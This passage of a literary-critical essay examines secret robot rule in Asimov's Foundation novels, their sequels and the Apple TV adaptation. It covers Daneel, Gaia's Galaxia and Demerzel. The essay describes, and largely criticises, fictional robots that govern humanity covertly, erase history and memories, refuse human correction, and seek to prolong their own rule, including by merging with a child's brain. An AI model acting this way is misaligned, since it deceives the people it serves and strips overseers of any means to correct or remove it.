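*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* questions this explanation, arguing that since the robots created Gaia, they could have posted Gaians around the solar system to turn back the occasional explorer, or moved somewhere less famous, such as the abandoned planet Aurora. The essay adds that they would have had to erase every book, film, scripture and trivia game on 25 million planets, including copies that people had lost or misfiled.

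A rough calculation, not taken from the essay, shows how hard it would be to remove every item that mentions Earth. If each planet had a thousand such items, the galaxy would hold 25 billion. Robots that missed only one in a million would leave 25,000 behind.

The novel's plot depends on such surviving traces. On Comporellon, whose people claim it is the oldest inhabited planet, a historian gives the travellers the coordinates of three Spacer worlds. In the ruins of one, Melpomenia, they find a plaque that lists all fifty Spacer worlds. Trevize plots their positions, sees that they form a rough sphere, and looks for Earth near the centre. A persistent searcher with a fast ship can overcome the erasure, but nearly everyone else never learns that there is anything to look for.

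Whatever Daneel intended, he hid more than Earth's location when he removed its history. That history includes the history of robots, and it might have led a historian to ask how the planet became radioactive. Removing it also removed the evidence of the worst thing that robots had done in humanity's name. A government that loses a few files can still face an inquiry, because people know that the government exists and that files are missing, but Daneel's subjects know neither of these things.

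### What restrains Daneel

Asimov gives Daneel several qualities that a human despot would lack. He cannot have children, so he won't found a dynasty, and he has no use for money or luxury. He interferes as little as he can, and he doubts his own judgement.

In the panel, Brin compares the robots to "trustworthy eunuchs" and sees them as Asimov's answer to the Second Foundation, which had come to look like a hereditary aristocracy. He thinks the Empire follows a Chinese model, in which loyal officials without heirs keep a conservative society stable. But palace eunuchs in the later Tang dynasty commanded troops and decided who would be emperor, so a lack of heirs does not keep officials from wanting to stay in control.

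Daneel wants to keep ruling, though not for his own sake. His first brain lasted ten thousand years, but each replacement has been more complex and more fragile, and the latest is failing after about six hundred years. He cannot design another, so he proposes to merge his mind with that of Fallom, a child from Solaria whom Trevize's party has brought to the Moon, and supervise humanity for a few more centuries. Daneel has no greed and no heir, but he still wants to use a child's brain to prolong his rule, and a child can't meaningfully consent to that.

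The Science Fiction Review's *Daneel Olivaw, Guardian of Humanity* presents Daneel as restrained, painstakingly calculating the smallest adjustment that will produce the result he needs, because even under the Zeroth Law he cannot harm a few people to benefit many without great strain. Yet the same article credits this gentle tweaking with producing the Galactic Empire. A tiny adjustment to one adviser's mood can start a war or prevent one. The adjustments also add up. One a day for eighteen thousand years would come to more than six and a half million, and keeping each one small does not limit their total effect.

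Daneel's self-doubt is the most attractive of these qualities. It leads him to look for a science to check his guesses, which the Speakers do not do. But he doubts his judgements much more than his right to make them, and he responds by acquiring better instruments, never by asking the people he governs.

These restraints all concern Daneel's character, whereas the four questions concern what other people can do, so the answers would be much the same if he were kinder or humbler. Nobody authorised him to rule, since Cleon believed he was appointing a human minister. The few people who know about him are mostly people he has chosen to work with, and none of them can correct him because the Zeroth Law lets him refuse their orders. His rule could end if he chose to stop or if his brain failed, but no citizen of the Empire could end it.

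The best argument for leaving Daneel in place is the disaster that eventually follows his departure. Seldon governs for ten years, then an assassin kills Cleon and a military junta rules for a decade. Reger similarly sees the Daneel of the later novels as a paternal figure like the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict", without whom humanity seems likely to sink into irrationality and violence. But the junta is better evidence that the Empire needed competent government than that the government had to be secret, because a state that had depended on a hidden minister for so long had little chance to learn to manage without one.

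### Masters who forget, servants who remember

Brin thinks the joined series reverses the roles of people and robots. People built robots to be predictable and to follow their programming, but he says that in Daneel's Empire humans are "predictable, and programmed", while the robots have memory and free will. He describes the humans' position this way: "We're allowed to cut our own meat, and think we're in charge."

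The loss of memory is almost literal, since Daneel remembers Earth and has made everyone else forget it. The loss of choice is only partial. People in the Empire still choose careers, marry and plot against ministers, but they cannot choose the overall direction of their society because they don't know that anyone is steering it. In the same discussion, Gregory Benford says that both series were always about control. The robot stories are about whether the Three Laws are enough to control robots, and the Foundation stories are about who controls history. When Asimov joined the two series, he put robots in control of history.

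In Brin's account, the older Laws still operate in these robots "like an itch to be scratched", so they would rather have a human order them to do what they have already decided to do. Such an order satisfies the Second Law only in form, because the human who gives it is doing what the robots want. Brin suggests that they shaped Seldon from his early years to be obsessed with predictability, and then asked him to design a society that would fit into equations. This is Brin's guess, since Asimov's novels do not show the robots interfering with Seldon's upbringing, but it fits the staged chase across Trantor, where Daneel created the situation in which Seldon would volunteer.

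The robots' freedom is limited too. In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Bear calls Daneel "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", after the secret society of conspiracy theories, but also notes that a robot must go on serving for ever. Daneel can choose his methods, and his human masters do not know that they could object, but he cannot stop protecting humanity while he believes that it needs him.

### Robots who disagree

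Asimov died before taking this further. The three authorised sequels do, and what follows is their authors' invention and not his.

Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997) explains how the Empire stayed the same for so long. Brin described the scheme to the panel, and Benford said he had put it straight into his manuscript. The scheme controls people mainly through prizes, so nobody needs to arrest them. The gentry compete for rank and believe they are in charge, while an honest and unimaginative civil service does the governing. Brilliant people compete for academic honours, and the system discourages them from having children. Public rewards encourage artists and other eccentrics to reveal themselves, and the authorities then find ways to isolate them.

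In Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), set around the time of Seldon's trial, Daneel faces the Calvinians, robots who reject the Zeroth Law and think people should know the truth. In Brin's outline for the panel, they came from Solaria, are much weaker than Daneel's side and have been hiding from him throughout the Empire's history. Their position is more appealing than Daneel's, but in practice they have not told humanity the truth either. They have the excuse that Daneel would destroy them, though their silence still leaves ordinary citizens ignorant.

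Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999) deals with what its characters call chaos. According to the Asimov Reviews review of the novel, whole planets break into periods of remarkable creativity that end in violent collapse. An infection affecting all humanity limits its ability to make great technical advances, and devices orbiting every inhabited planet control people's emotions. The reviewer admires the novel but cannot believe that nobody on 25 million planets ever noticed the devices.

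If every burst of creativity ends in slaughter, Daneel has a serious reason to suppress it. Brin's reply in the panel is that some worlds will go mad, but sooner or later one will break through to something better. If, to use invented figures, each burst had a one per cent chance of lasting success, a hundred independent bursts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and three hundred would give 95 per cent. Hundreds of planets would be ruined in the process, and a decent person might well refuse to allow that. But Daneel cannot find out whether the true chance is one per cent or zero while he keeps suppressing the bursts. He also has a personal stake in the answer, because inventive people might reinvent robots and work out who governs them.

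In *Foundation's Triumph*, Brin shows how much the robots' care depends on usefulness. Three of them, disguised as humans, guard the elderly Seldon until he has recorded his messages for the vault on Terminus. They leave him at the recording studio as soon as the last message is safe, because Daneel has urgent work for them elsewhere. Dors, who is still active in this novel, would probably have stayed. She defies Daneel's orders and races to find Seldon.

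Several robot factions also want him, because they think a human being of his standing could settle their quarrel. One of them kidnaps him, takes him to Earth, and offers to send him five hundred years forward, to when Daneel reveals his plan, so that he can judge it. At last somebody suggests that a human should be able to correct Daneel. The arrangement is odd, though, because the only judge has owed his career to Daneel since he was a young man, and the people Daneel has ruled still know nothing about it.

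### Demerzel on television

Apple's television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, puts the minister at the centre of the story. Its Demerzel, played by Laura Birn, is a female-looking robot and the last known survivor of a war that humans won. She serves three clones of Cleon I, a boy, a man in his prime and an old man, who rule together as Brothers Dawn, Day and Dusk. The second season reveals that she holds the real power. When a clone threatens her plans, she may kill him and replace him with another clone.

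Unlike Daneel, this Demerzel has a master. The first Cleon found her dismembered in a secret cell and eventually released her, but only after implanting a chip that bound her to his dynasty. TechRadar's *Foundation season 3 ending explained* calls her the Empire's enslaved robot. She can overrule any living emperor to protect the dynasty, and no later emperor can release her from the first Cleon's order. The series thus puts its hidden ruler under the human control that Asimov's lacks, but this control protects a family and does nothing for the public.

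The television series introduces the Zeroth Law in the premiere of its third season, in 2025. Demerzel explains that the law allowed robots to fight people in the war, since it would "prioritize humanity as a whole over the fate of any one human". Looper notes that Asimov took several books to work towards the idea. In *Robots and Empire*, two robots arrive at the law in private, whereas in the series one side in an open war uses it as justification.

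Demerzel makes this confession to a priestess, whose memory she wipes after each meeting. During the season she also admits that she was behind the bombing of Trantor's space elevator, which killed millions and indirectly led to the Foundation. She evidently wants somebody to hear what she has done, but she makes sure nobody can act on it. The scenes dramatise Daneel's self-doubt better than anything in the novels, and they show that this doubt does little to help anybody else.

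In the finale, the current Dusk, renamed Brother Darkness, destroys almost all the clones in storage. According to Gizmodo's *The 6 Biggest Moments in the Shocking Foundation Season 3 Finale*, Demerzel's programming requires her to serve the Empire no matter what. Darkness exploits this by putting a surviving baby clone in the path of a disintegrating beam, which destroys both Demerzel and the child when she steps in to shield it. /Film's *Foundation Season 3's Most Tragic Death, Explained By The Showrunner* adds that Brother Day had been trying to free her from that programming and help her find other robots. So a human does end this robot's rule, but he murders her in order to rule alone.

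The last scene reveals other robots on Earth's Moon, a twist that Inverse connects with *Foundation and Earth*. Apple (2025) has renewed the series with new showrunners. Eddy (2026) reports in *May the Light Never Dim* that Lee Pace, who plays Brother Day, will return, and that one of the robots on the Moon looks just like him. Hernández Luján (2026) reports in *Fundación temporada 4* that the fourth season is due in 2027.

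## Gaia and Galaxia: removing the ruler by merging the ruled

In the novels, Galaxia is the project of Daneel, the robot on Earth's Moon, and it should make rulers like him unnecessary. All the earlier controllers are separate from the people they control, and people who find out object that somebody else is running their lives. Galaxia would end this separation by joining everyone in the galaxy into one mind, so that the mind's decisions would also be theirs. Asimov shows this working on one planet, Gaia, before any character proposes it for the rest of the galaxy.

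### A planet with one mind

In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Mayor Branno sends Golan Trevize into exile with the historian Janov Pelorat. Officially they are looking for Earth, but Branno hopes Trevize will draw out the Second Foundation. They end up on Gaia, where a young woman named Bliss tells them she is Gaia, as are everyone else on the planet, the animals, the plants, the rocks and the walls of the houses.

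Bliss is an individual as well as part of Gaia, and no planetary brain controls her. Each part of Gaia has as much awareness as its structure can support, so a person has a great deal and a rock has hardly any. Bliss has her own body, opinions and sense of humour, and she and Pelorat become lovers. But she also shares the whole planet's memory and feelings and takes part in its decisions. On the bookseller Ark's website, the publisher describes privacy on Gaia as "incomprehensible".

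Gaians live by one rule, adapted from the First Law of Robotics. In Fandom's wording, Gaia "may not harm life" or, through inaction, "allow life to come to harm".

Extending the law to all life changes what counts as harm. Gaians still eat, and Bliss explains that their food is part of Gaia both before and after the meal. Gaia therefore loses nothing when a Gaian eats a rabbit, although the rabbit loses its life. In practice, the rule protects the whole and lets parts die when the whole can spare them. Trevize dislikes the idea of becoming a dispensable part of a larger organism, and Gaian meals suggest he is right that joining Gaia would make him one.

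Wimmer and Wilkins point out in *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov* that Gaia has enough mental power to force its way of life on the galaxy, but that its ethics forbid this. Gaians share a conscience and suffer if they mistreat others.

Gaia could break the rule by forcing quadrillions of people to join a shared mind, which might harm them, or by doing nothing and allowing the harm that would follow if the two Foundations fought over the galaxy. It cannot work out which would be worse, so it looks for somebody else to decide.

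### Trevize decides for the galaxy

Gaia arranges for three ships to meet nearby. Branno arrives in a warship with a shield against mental attack. Stor Gendibal, the young Speaker, tries to overpower her, but neither can win. Then Sura Novi, the farm woman travelling with Gendibal, reveals that she belongs to Gaia and joins the deadlock. According to Wimmer and Wilkins, Novi herself had not known about the deception until then.

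Trevize has to break the deadlock through his ship's computer. Gaia has chosen him because he has an almost unfailing gift for reaching the right decision on too little information. It wants his judgement on three possible futures:

- Branno's Foundation would conquer the galaxy and hold it by force. Novi predicts that this would be the first Empire over again, and that wars would eventually destroy it.
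- Gendibal's colleagues would run a peaceful, paternalistic empire by constant calculation. Novi calls this "a dead end".
- Gaia would extend its shared mind to every inhabited planet, and eventually to the stars and the gas between them, to form Galaxia.

Novi promises that Galaxia will repeat none of the old mistakes, and Gendibal mutters that it will make new ones. She replies that Gaia has had thousands of years to deal with those, but he points out that it has not done so on the scale of a galaxy. His objection is a good one, because a village's ability to settle its affairs at a meeting does not show that a continent could do the same.

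Wimmer and Wilkins think Asimov supports Novi's case by reminding readers of his earlier books. They connect the First Foundation's future with *Pebble in the Sky*, in which a rigid Empire provokes the people of Earth into trying to wipe out everyone else. They connect the Second Foundation's future with *The End of Eternity* (1955), in which a secret organisation of time travellers stifles humanity by repeatedly altering history for the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The Second Foundation and the time travellers both call a trainee a "Cub". Gaia's counterparts are the robots, whose record in Asimov's fiction is much better. Wimmer and Wilkins conclude that there is good reason to think Trevize chooses correctly, though they share his misgivings about the loss of individuality.

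This only shows that the other two futures are bad. Nobody offers Trevize a galaxy of independent planets, or the chance to tell the public what is going on, and he doesn't ask for either.

Trevize chooses Galaxia. Gaia then alters the memories of Branno and Gendibal, who go home believing that they have each won a minor victory and that Gaia does not exist. Gaia has made sure that the leaders best placed to resist Galaxia won't do so, and it evidently does not count this as harm.

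### Slow enough to undo?

Trevize mainly follows a feeling that he cannot explain, and he resents being used as a "black box" that gives answers without reasons. But at the end of the novel he gives one practical reason, which is that he could be wrong and Galaxia is the only one of the three choices he could reverse. Either Foundation might seize the galaxy quickly, whereas merging millions of planets into one mind will be slow enough to leave time to correct a mistake.

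This is a sensible way to choose when you aren't sure, but it depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Galaxia starts with one planet, doubles at regular intervals, and takes three hundred years to reach all 25 million. It would have to double about 24.6 times, or about once every twelve years.

| Years since the choice | Planets in Galaxia | Share of the galaxy |
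|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 200 | 85,000 | 0.3% |
| 288 | 12.5 million | 50% |
| 300 | 25 million | 100% |

Trevize is therefore right for two centuries, when stopping Galaxia would affect almost nobody. But almost no one would have reason to worry about it during that time, and half of the galaxy would join in the last twelve years. Trevize would be long dead by then. He has told nobody outside his own party, and Gaia has removed the other witnesses' memories.

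Someone would also need the power to stop Galaxia. As a single planet, Gaia could already hold off a Foundation warship and a Speaker. Even if Trevize changes his mind, Galaxia will stop only if Gaia agrees.

A completed Galaxia would be much harder to undo than either empire, because no one in it would be in a position to revolt. Subjects can revolt against an emperor, and the first Galactic Empire eventually fell.

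### Looking for a reason

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Trevize sets out with Pelorat and Bliss to find an argument for a decision he has already made. He still hates the thought of losing his individuality. Someone has removed every reference to Earth from the library on Trantor, and Gaia denies doing it. Trevize feels he can't be sure of his choice until he knows why they were removed.

On the way, Bliss argues that isolated planets decay. Only feral dogs are left on Aurora, once the leading Spacer world. Melpomenia has lost most of its air, and a moss is taking it over. Solaria has twelve hundred inhabitants, each alone on a vast estate, and Bliss compares it to a cancer. Wimmer and Wilkins, in *Home again, home again, in so many ways*, treat these planets as test cases for her theory.

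They are a poor test of Galaxia, though, because they cut themselves off, and people can avoid that without sharing a mind. Terminus has traded and quarrelled with its neighbours for five hundred years and is thriving.

Bliss also has a mixed record as the representative of a superior intelligence, about what one would expect from an intelligent companion who was not part of Gaia. She mocks Trevize for carrying weapons on Aurora, and then he uses one to help save the party from the dogs. She does better on the planet Alpha, where she distrusts a woman who turns out to have infected Trevize with a deadly virus.

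### Daneel explains Gaia

Earth turns out to be dead, but Daneel is waiting on its Moon. Gaians had already told Trevize that robots helped form their planet. Daneel now says he founded it himself because of the Zeroth Law.

Daneel faced the same difficulty that killed Giskard, who, according to Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw*, could point to an individual but not to humanity. If all human beings became a single organism, humanity would be as concrete as one person, and the Zeroth Law would have a definite object.

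Daneel found this hard. People would form such an organism only if they valued it above their own individuality, so he gave the Gaians a mental equivalent of the Laws of Robotics. Then he discovered that a shared mind of humans alone was unstable. He had to add animals, then plants, then rocks, and the smallest version that would hold together was a whole planet with a stable ecology. While the work was going badly, he encouraged psychohistory as a second-best solution.

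The robot Daneel adopted the Zeroth Law to protect humanity, but he found that it didn't fit humanity and set about changing people to fit it. On Gaia, he has built laws into people similar to those that people once built into robots to make them safe.

The merger would solve part of the measurement problem. If Galaxia were in pain, it could tell Daneel, and he would not have to infer it from the behaviour of millions of planets. But he would still need to know whether Galaxia was better off than the separate peoples it replaced, and merging 25 million societies into one would leave him nothing to compare it with. He could no longer watch one planet try a policy that its neighbour rejects, as he can today.

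### The third condition

Trevize finds his reason during this conversation. He has suspected for some time that psychohistory needs a third condition, besides a large population and a secret forecast, that was so obvious nobody thought to write it down. He now realises that this condition is the assumption that human beings are the only intelligent species.

Seldon needed it because his equations describe how large numbers of humans react to events. A species with different fears and desires would react differently, and humans would have to react to something the equations don't cover. The Plan would then be useless as a guide, no matter how large the population was or how little it knew.

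As far as Trevize knows, the condition has held in this galaxy. But he thinks an invader from another galaxy could exploit human rivalries and defeat one side after another. In the speech that Reger quotes, he calls Galaxia the only true defence, because it "cannot be turned against itself". He is now satisfied that he chose correctly.

Trevize expects humanity to be safe if it can go undisturbed for a few more centuries, which he describes as little more than a ten-thousandth of the time civilisation has existed. His arithmetic is wrong. Civilisation in his day is roughly 25,000 years old, so a ten-thousandth would be two and a half years, and a few centuries is more like one per cent.

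The correct figure allows a rough estimate of the danger. If something has not happened for T years, and we know nothing else about it, one rule of thumb puts the chance that it will happen in the next t years at t/(T + t). The rule assumes that the present is neither unusually early nor unusually late in the wait.

The chance of an invasion during the three hundred years that Galaxia might need is 300/25,300, or about 1.2 per cent. Over the next 25,000 years, it is 50 per cent. These are guesses, but they suggest that Trevize has reason to worry about the long term and no reason to hurry. If Gaia spent an extra three hundred years explaining Galaxia and asking people whether they wanted to join, the risk of an invasion before it was finished would rise by about one percentage point, to about 2.3 per cent.

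Trevize also moves too quickly from unity to merger. Countries can fight a common enemy under a joint command and go back to governing themselves afterwards. An alliance may fall apart when one member sees an advantage in leaving, and Trevize could fairly say that Galaxia wouldn't. But Galaxia would give an invader with powers like the Mule's a single mind to capture, whereas the invader would have to win over the members of an alliance one at a time.

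Gaia is a bad example of a mind that nobody can turn against itself. In *Foundation's Edge*, Gaians say that the Mule was a renegade Gaian who left the planet. He conquered much of the galaxy and did more damage to the Plan than all the First Foundation's other enemies combined.

### The child from Solaria

The last character to bear on Trevize's choice is Fallom, a Solarian child. Solarians have redesigned themselves as hermaphrodites whose extra brain lobes draw energy from their surroundings and run everything on their estates. One of them, Sarton Bander, calls other people "half-humans" and is about to kill the travellers for landing when Bliss deflects the attack and accidentally kills Bander. As they escape, the travellers find Fallom, Bander's heir. Other Solarians would kill the child, so the travellers take Fallom with them, and Bliss decides to call Fallom "she".

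Daneel plans to merge his brain with Fallom's because Solarians live for centuries and their brains have capacities that other people's lack. He intends to use the extra time to see Galaxia through.

That plan undermines Galaxia's purpose as a society without a ruler. A robot merged with a Solarian will be in charge for the centuries Galaxia takes to form. Neither belongs to Gaia, and together they will become a new kind of mind. Daneel may mean to step down when Galaxia can manage by itself, but he will decide when that is.

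Fallom's presence also casts doubt on the argument Trevize has just worked out. Trevize says that humanity will be safe because "it is not as though we had the enemy already here among us". As he says it, he feels a twinge of trouble and avoids looking down at Fallom, whose eyes rest on him "unfathomably". The novel ends there, at the latest point in the fictional history that Asimov's Foundation novels reach.

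Wimmer and Wilkins both find this a bleak ending for a series that champions humanity, and Wimmer suspects that Asimov was tired of the book. Wilkins mentions an unsourced report that Asimov planned a sequel with the Solarians as villains. That would make sense, since Bander expects the half-humans to die out, after which each Solarian will take a planet.

Fallom has done nothing to deserve the suspicion. She plays the flute beautifully, using only her mind, and on the approach to Earth she was trying to make the ship's computer find the way home. But if Solarians no longer count as human, the third condition has already failed, and the first non-human intelligence to threaten the galaxy may be descended from humans who altered themselves. Trevize has been looking for that threat in other galaxies, while Fallom is in the room with him. Robots and Gaia also cast doubt on the condition.

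### Reger's case for Galaxia

Reger reads Galaxia more favourably. He sees a steady movement in Asimov's fiction towards larger political units, from nations to a world government to a galactic empire, with Galaxia as its culmination. In his view, Galaxia "sidesteps the authoritarian political structure" that any empire must have. Its members remain separate individuals with their own awareness. They live in harmony because each can see the larger whole, so nobody has to make them obey.

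He supports this with Plato's comparison between a city and a soul. People are at war with themselves when their desires conflict, and they recover when reason takes charge. Cities can be divided or united in the same way. Reger, like Goldberg, compares the Second Foundation to Plato's rulers. He treats the First Foundation as the military and scientific arm and everyone else as traders, and Galaxia abolishes these classes.

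Reger also points out that Asimov had tried the idea before. In "The Last Question" (1956), humanity becomes a single mind named Man, which finally merges with a computer and restarts the universe. Asimov Reviews mentions "Green Patches", in which Asimov treats a similar shared mind as repellent.

Much of Reger's case holds up for people who already live on Gaia. Unlike the Speakers, Gaia keeps no secrets from the people it governs, because everyone has access to the same memory. A Gaian can find out why the planet has done something, while few citizens of a democracy can find out the same about their government.

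The comparison with Plato is awkward for Reger, though. In Plato's well-ordered soul, reason masters appetite, so one part still rules the others. If Galaxia works like that, Reger needs to say which part rules. If it doesn't, the comparison explains very little.

His argument also overlooks how Galaxia is chosen, because it describes Galaxia only after everybody has joined. Trevize alone made that choice for them. He had been elected to a council seat on Terminus, which gave him no authority over the rest of the galaxy, and he lost even that seat when Branno exiled him. Nobody else knew there was a decision to make, whereas the Empire's subjects at least knew they had an emperor.

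### What happens to people who disagree

A farmer on a distant planet might learn about Galaxia and want no part of it. Once it reaches her planet, she will probably stop objecting. She will feel what everyone else feels, and she may see her old reluctance as loneliness.

Joining Galaxia differs from being persuaded by a good argument, although Gaia could call it persuasion because both change people's minds. After an argument, the farmer could still go over the reasons, find a flaw and change her mind back. Joining Galaxia changes the mind she would use to look for the flaw, so her later contentment, like Arkady Darell's, would prove nothing.

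Gaians could answer that everyone grows up in a society they did not choose, which shapes what they want. This is true, and a child born on Gaia may be no less free than one born on Trantor. Bliss believes she has lost nothing. But a child on Trantor can read about other ways of life, meet people who live differently, and perhaps move away. These freedoms are limited, and many people never use them, but they let a society's critics point to something better.

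A dissenter in Galaxia would have no outside society to point to as an alternative and nowhere to go. The Mule could leave Gaia because the rest of the galaxy lay outside it, but Galaxia would include every planet and star. Leaving it would mean reaching another galaxy, which no ship in the novels can do.

Gaia could avoid much of this by inviting planets to join one at a time, leaving some outside permanently, and letting members withdraw. Such a Galaxia would still have its shared memory, and its members would still look after one another. But it would not give Daneel a single humanity to protect, and Trevize could no longer promise that any invader would find it united. Compulsory membership therefore suits the Zeroth Law and the war plan better than it suits the people who have to join.

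### Who taught Trevize to trust himself?

In the panel discussion by Bear and colleagues, the moderator, Joseph Miller, finds it significant that a human has to make the final choice after robots have worked in the background for so long. He compares Trevize to the observer in some accounts of quantum mechanics, whose measurement settles what had been undecided. Miller adds that humanity's future had to be one of the three on offer. Brin replies that this is what the robots tell Trevize: "They would put it that way, wouldn't they?"

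Brin insists that nobody, Trevize included, can have a psychic power of always being right, and that Asimov knew it. He suggests instead that the robots raised Trevize to believe in his own judgement, "so he will ultimately order them to do what they've already decided to do". The robots would then have the human instruction they crave, and Trevize would think he had given it freely.

Asimov's novels contain no such upbringing. Daneel says he steered Trevize towards Gaia but did not interfere with his decision. He also says he needed a human to choose because the Laws would not let him or Gaia take that risk. Trevize's misery also counts against Brin's version, since robots who had spent decades preparing him to choose Galaxia could surely have taught him to like it.

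However, only Daneel vouches for Trevize's independence, and Daneel can alter minds and needs Trevize to be independent. Trevize's conviction also comes without reasons and overrides everything he wants, and an implanted one might feel much the same.

Even an honest Gaia could easily have fooled itself about his gift. Suppose, in an example not taken from Asimov or Brin, that ten quadrillion people each make fifty two-way choices by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all fifty right is one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion, so about nine people would have a perfect record through luck alone. If Gaia searched the galaxy for someone who was always right, it would find one of them, and that person would be no more likely than anyone else to get the fifty-first choice right.

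Asimov plainly means the gift to be real, so this is a criticism of Gaia's evidence more than of his plot. But Brin's suspicion still stands even if the gift is real and the robots never tampered with Trevize. They and Gaia chose him, wrote the question and limited him to three answers, and with that much control they would seldom need to interfere with his decision.

### Brin reopens the question

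Brin told the panel that Galaxia seems to end "the adventure of human individuality" for good. He was sure Asimov would have added another layer if he had lived. Brin regards Gaia as a robot's idea of how humans might become gods, simple and predictable, with hidden robots still giving directions.

In *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), Brin uses the infection that holds back human inventiveness to set up a different ending. According to Asimov Reviews, if people overcome the infection, they may reach a higher state as individuals, and human society could then absorb Gaia, just as Gaia had meant to absorb human society. The reviewer is delighted, because Gaia had never been popular with readers, and says Brin in effect undoes much of Asimov's two novels about Trevize. But Brin only makes this outcome possible. His novel takes place five centuries before Trevize's choice, and nobody has written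 the story in which Gaia fails.

A note at the start of *Foundation* (1951) says that the quotations from the *Encyclopedia Galactica* come from its 116th edition, published on Terminus in year 1020 of the Foundation's calendar, and are used with the publisher's permission. Trevize makes his choice in 498, so Galaxia should be finished, or close to it, by 1020. A galaxy with a single memory would have no need for an encyclopedia or a separate publisher to grant permission to quote it. The note therefore leaves open the possibility that Galaxia fails, but Asimov wrote it about thirty years before he thought of Gaia, so it is not evidence that he planned that outcome.

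## Do the novels warn against guardianship or defend it?

Asimov died without writing a book that settled what he thought of Galaxia, so critics have had to infer his view of guardianship from the order of his solutions, the tone in which he wrote about them, and what he said about politics outside his fiction. They disagree sharply about whether he spent his career finding fault with secret rulers or looking for better ones. Both sides have good evidence, because he rejects most of the guardians he invents and then replaces them with others.

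### Did Asimov correct himself?

David Brin gives the most generous account, reading each of Asimov's solutions as a criticism of the one before. In the panel discussion by Bear and colleagues, he divides the series into four phases. At first, huge populations behave like a gas and need no guide. Asimov then saw that disturbances would spoil any forecast of their behavior, so he added the Second Foundation. This created a permanent upper class, so he put robots over it. The robots left people with no control over their own future, so he proposed Gaia. In his 2015 essay, Brin calls the Second Foundation's hereditary rule a "moral flaw" that offended Asimov's "liberal-democratic sensibilities" once he noticed it.

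The first correction wasn't Asimov's idea, though. According to Reger, he was reluctant to explore how psychohistory might fail, and wrote about the Mule because his editor, John W. Campbell, insisted. The last two steps are also in the wrong order. Asimov introduced Gaia first, and revealed that Daneel was behind it only in a later book. He had time to write two more Foundation novels after that, and in both he went back to show how Daneel and Seldon had set everything up. He may have done this only because he was stuck for a sequel. Brin's confidence that another correction was coming is based only on hints in the novels.

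Asimov already knew of the Second Foundation's flaw in 1949, when he published the First Speaker's lesson to the Student, which states it. If his view later changed, it was because the flaw had begun to bother him.

Brin reminds the panel that Asimov sometimes wrote in favour of free people running their own lives. He mentions the energetic early Terminus and *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951), in which the rebels' great secret turns out to be the United States Constitution. The second example is weak because, as Reger notes, Asimov regretted that ending and included it only at an editor's insistence. Terminus is the better example, although its citizens run their own lives inside a Plan they can't see.

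### What the plots needed

A less flattering explanation is that Asimov kept running out of suspense. Asimov Reviews points out that once psychohistory works, "You always know the Foundation will win." The Mule made the outcome uncertain, the Second Foundation made it certain again, and Gaia, which can overpower both Foundations, restored the uncertainty. The reviewer therefore considers Gaia "not so much representative of Asimov's thinking" as a way to keep the story moving. The suspense didn't last, because Gaia was also unbeatable.

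Asimov describes working in much this way. He ended the first story on a cliffhanger so that Campbell would have to buy a second, then had no idea how to continue. He found a way forward after talking with the writer Frederik Pohl on the Brooklyn Bridge, though he could not remember what Pohl had said. When he finished *Foundation's Edge* forty years later, he noticed "one glaring little item" he had left unresolved and admitted that it pointed straight to a sequel. The Second Foundation also stayed hidden at least once because Campbell, the editor, refused to let the series end.

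The need for suspense explains when the new controllers appear, but not why they are always secret benefactors. Terminus could have found the Speakers and tried them in public, or aliens could have invaded, and either would have been exciting enough. Greg Bear told the panel that Campbell didn't want aliens who were cleverer than humans, but Campbell had been dead for eleven years when Gaia appeared, so his preference no longer ruled them out.

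Asimov may have hidden his guardians partly because he liked detective stories. The critic James Gunn, whose remark encouraged Asimov to write the sequels, credited the trilogy with a "detective-story fascination". A detective story needs someone behind events whom the reader does not identify until near the end. A novelist who plots this way will tend to keep his rulers secret whether or not he approves of secret rule.

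Gregory Benford, who thinks control is the central problem of both the robot and the Foundation stories, gives the panel another reason. Once you fix things with one conspiracy, he says, "you're probably going to need another one." He doesn't explain why, but secrecy seems to be the cause. People hurt by a public authority can complain, and others can investigate and correct its mistakes, but people hurt by a secret one don't know whom to blame, and an open investigation would end the secrecy. Only somebody who also works in secret can repair the damage and keep the arrangement going, so once Asimov had hidden his first guardians, he more or less had to hide whoever corrected them.

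Benford blamed the intellectual climate of Asimov's youth and called Marxism a giant conspiracy theory of history. Carl Freedman, a critic in the audience, objected that Marxists think history happens "behind the backs" of the people who believe they are making it, so no group of plotters could be driving it. Freedman was right about the theory. Benford answered that Communists did organise in secret cells, which is true but concerns their methods rather than their theory of history.

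### Better guardians, never none

*Lectio praecursoria* (Käkelä, 2017), a lecture given at the defence of a doctoral thesis on Asimov, also notes that the elites in these novels often turn out to be "controlled by even more concealed power elites". Käkelä's conclusion is darker than Brin's, because the usual remedy for resentment in these stories is to hide the elites better.

Käkelä does not think Asimov was a pessimist. Campbell's motto for a technical civilisation was "There must be a better way of doing this", and Asimov's characters keep looking for a better way, hoping that people will someday know enough to avoid their old mistakes. But an engineer's pleasure in solving the problem can lead to neglect of the ethics. In an earlier article, Käkelä observes that the benevolence of Asimov's elites is "as if automated" by their reliance on science and reason, so the stories seem to need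 no discussion of whether the elites deserve trust.

This fits the novels better than Brin's reading. Asimov criticizes particular guardians: the Plan cannot account for a mutant, the Speakers are arrogant, and the robots can't tell what harms humanity. Each criticism is a reason to look for a better guardian. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* reaches a similar verdict after a reading of all seven novels. It finds that every serious candidate for running the galaxy includes some group that "Knows Better", and that none gives individuals as much freedom and responsibility as possible. Even Trevize, who hates being managed, chooses Galaxia for everyone and hopes to stay out of it himself.

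### The distant bureaucrat

Outside his fiction, Asimov argued openly for uniting states under larger governments. Reger describes "Unification", an editorial Asimov wrote for his science fiction magazine in August 1987. A patriotic reader had complained about stories in which the United States gives way to a world or interplanetary government. Asimov replied that, historically, those who unite do better. His examples were the Greek cities, which refused to unite and fell first to Macedon and then to Rome, and the thirteen American states, which gave up some of their sovereignty and prospered. He wrote that somebody was bound to govern him, "either a distant bureaucrat, or the neighborhood bully", and that he preferred the bureaucrat.

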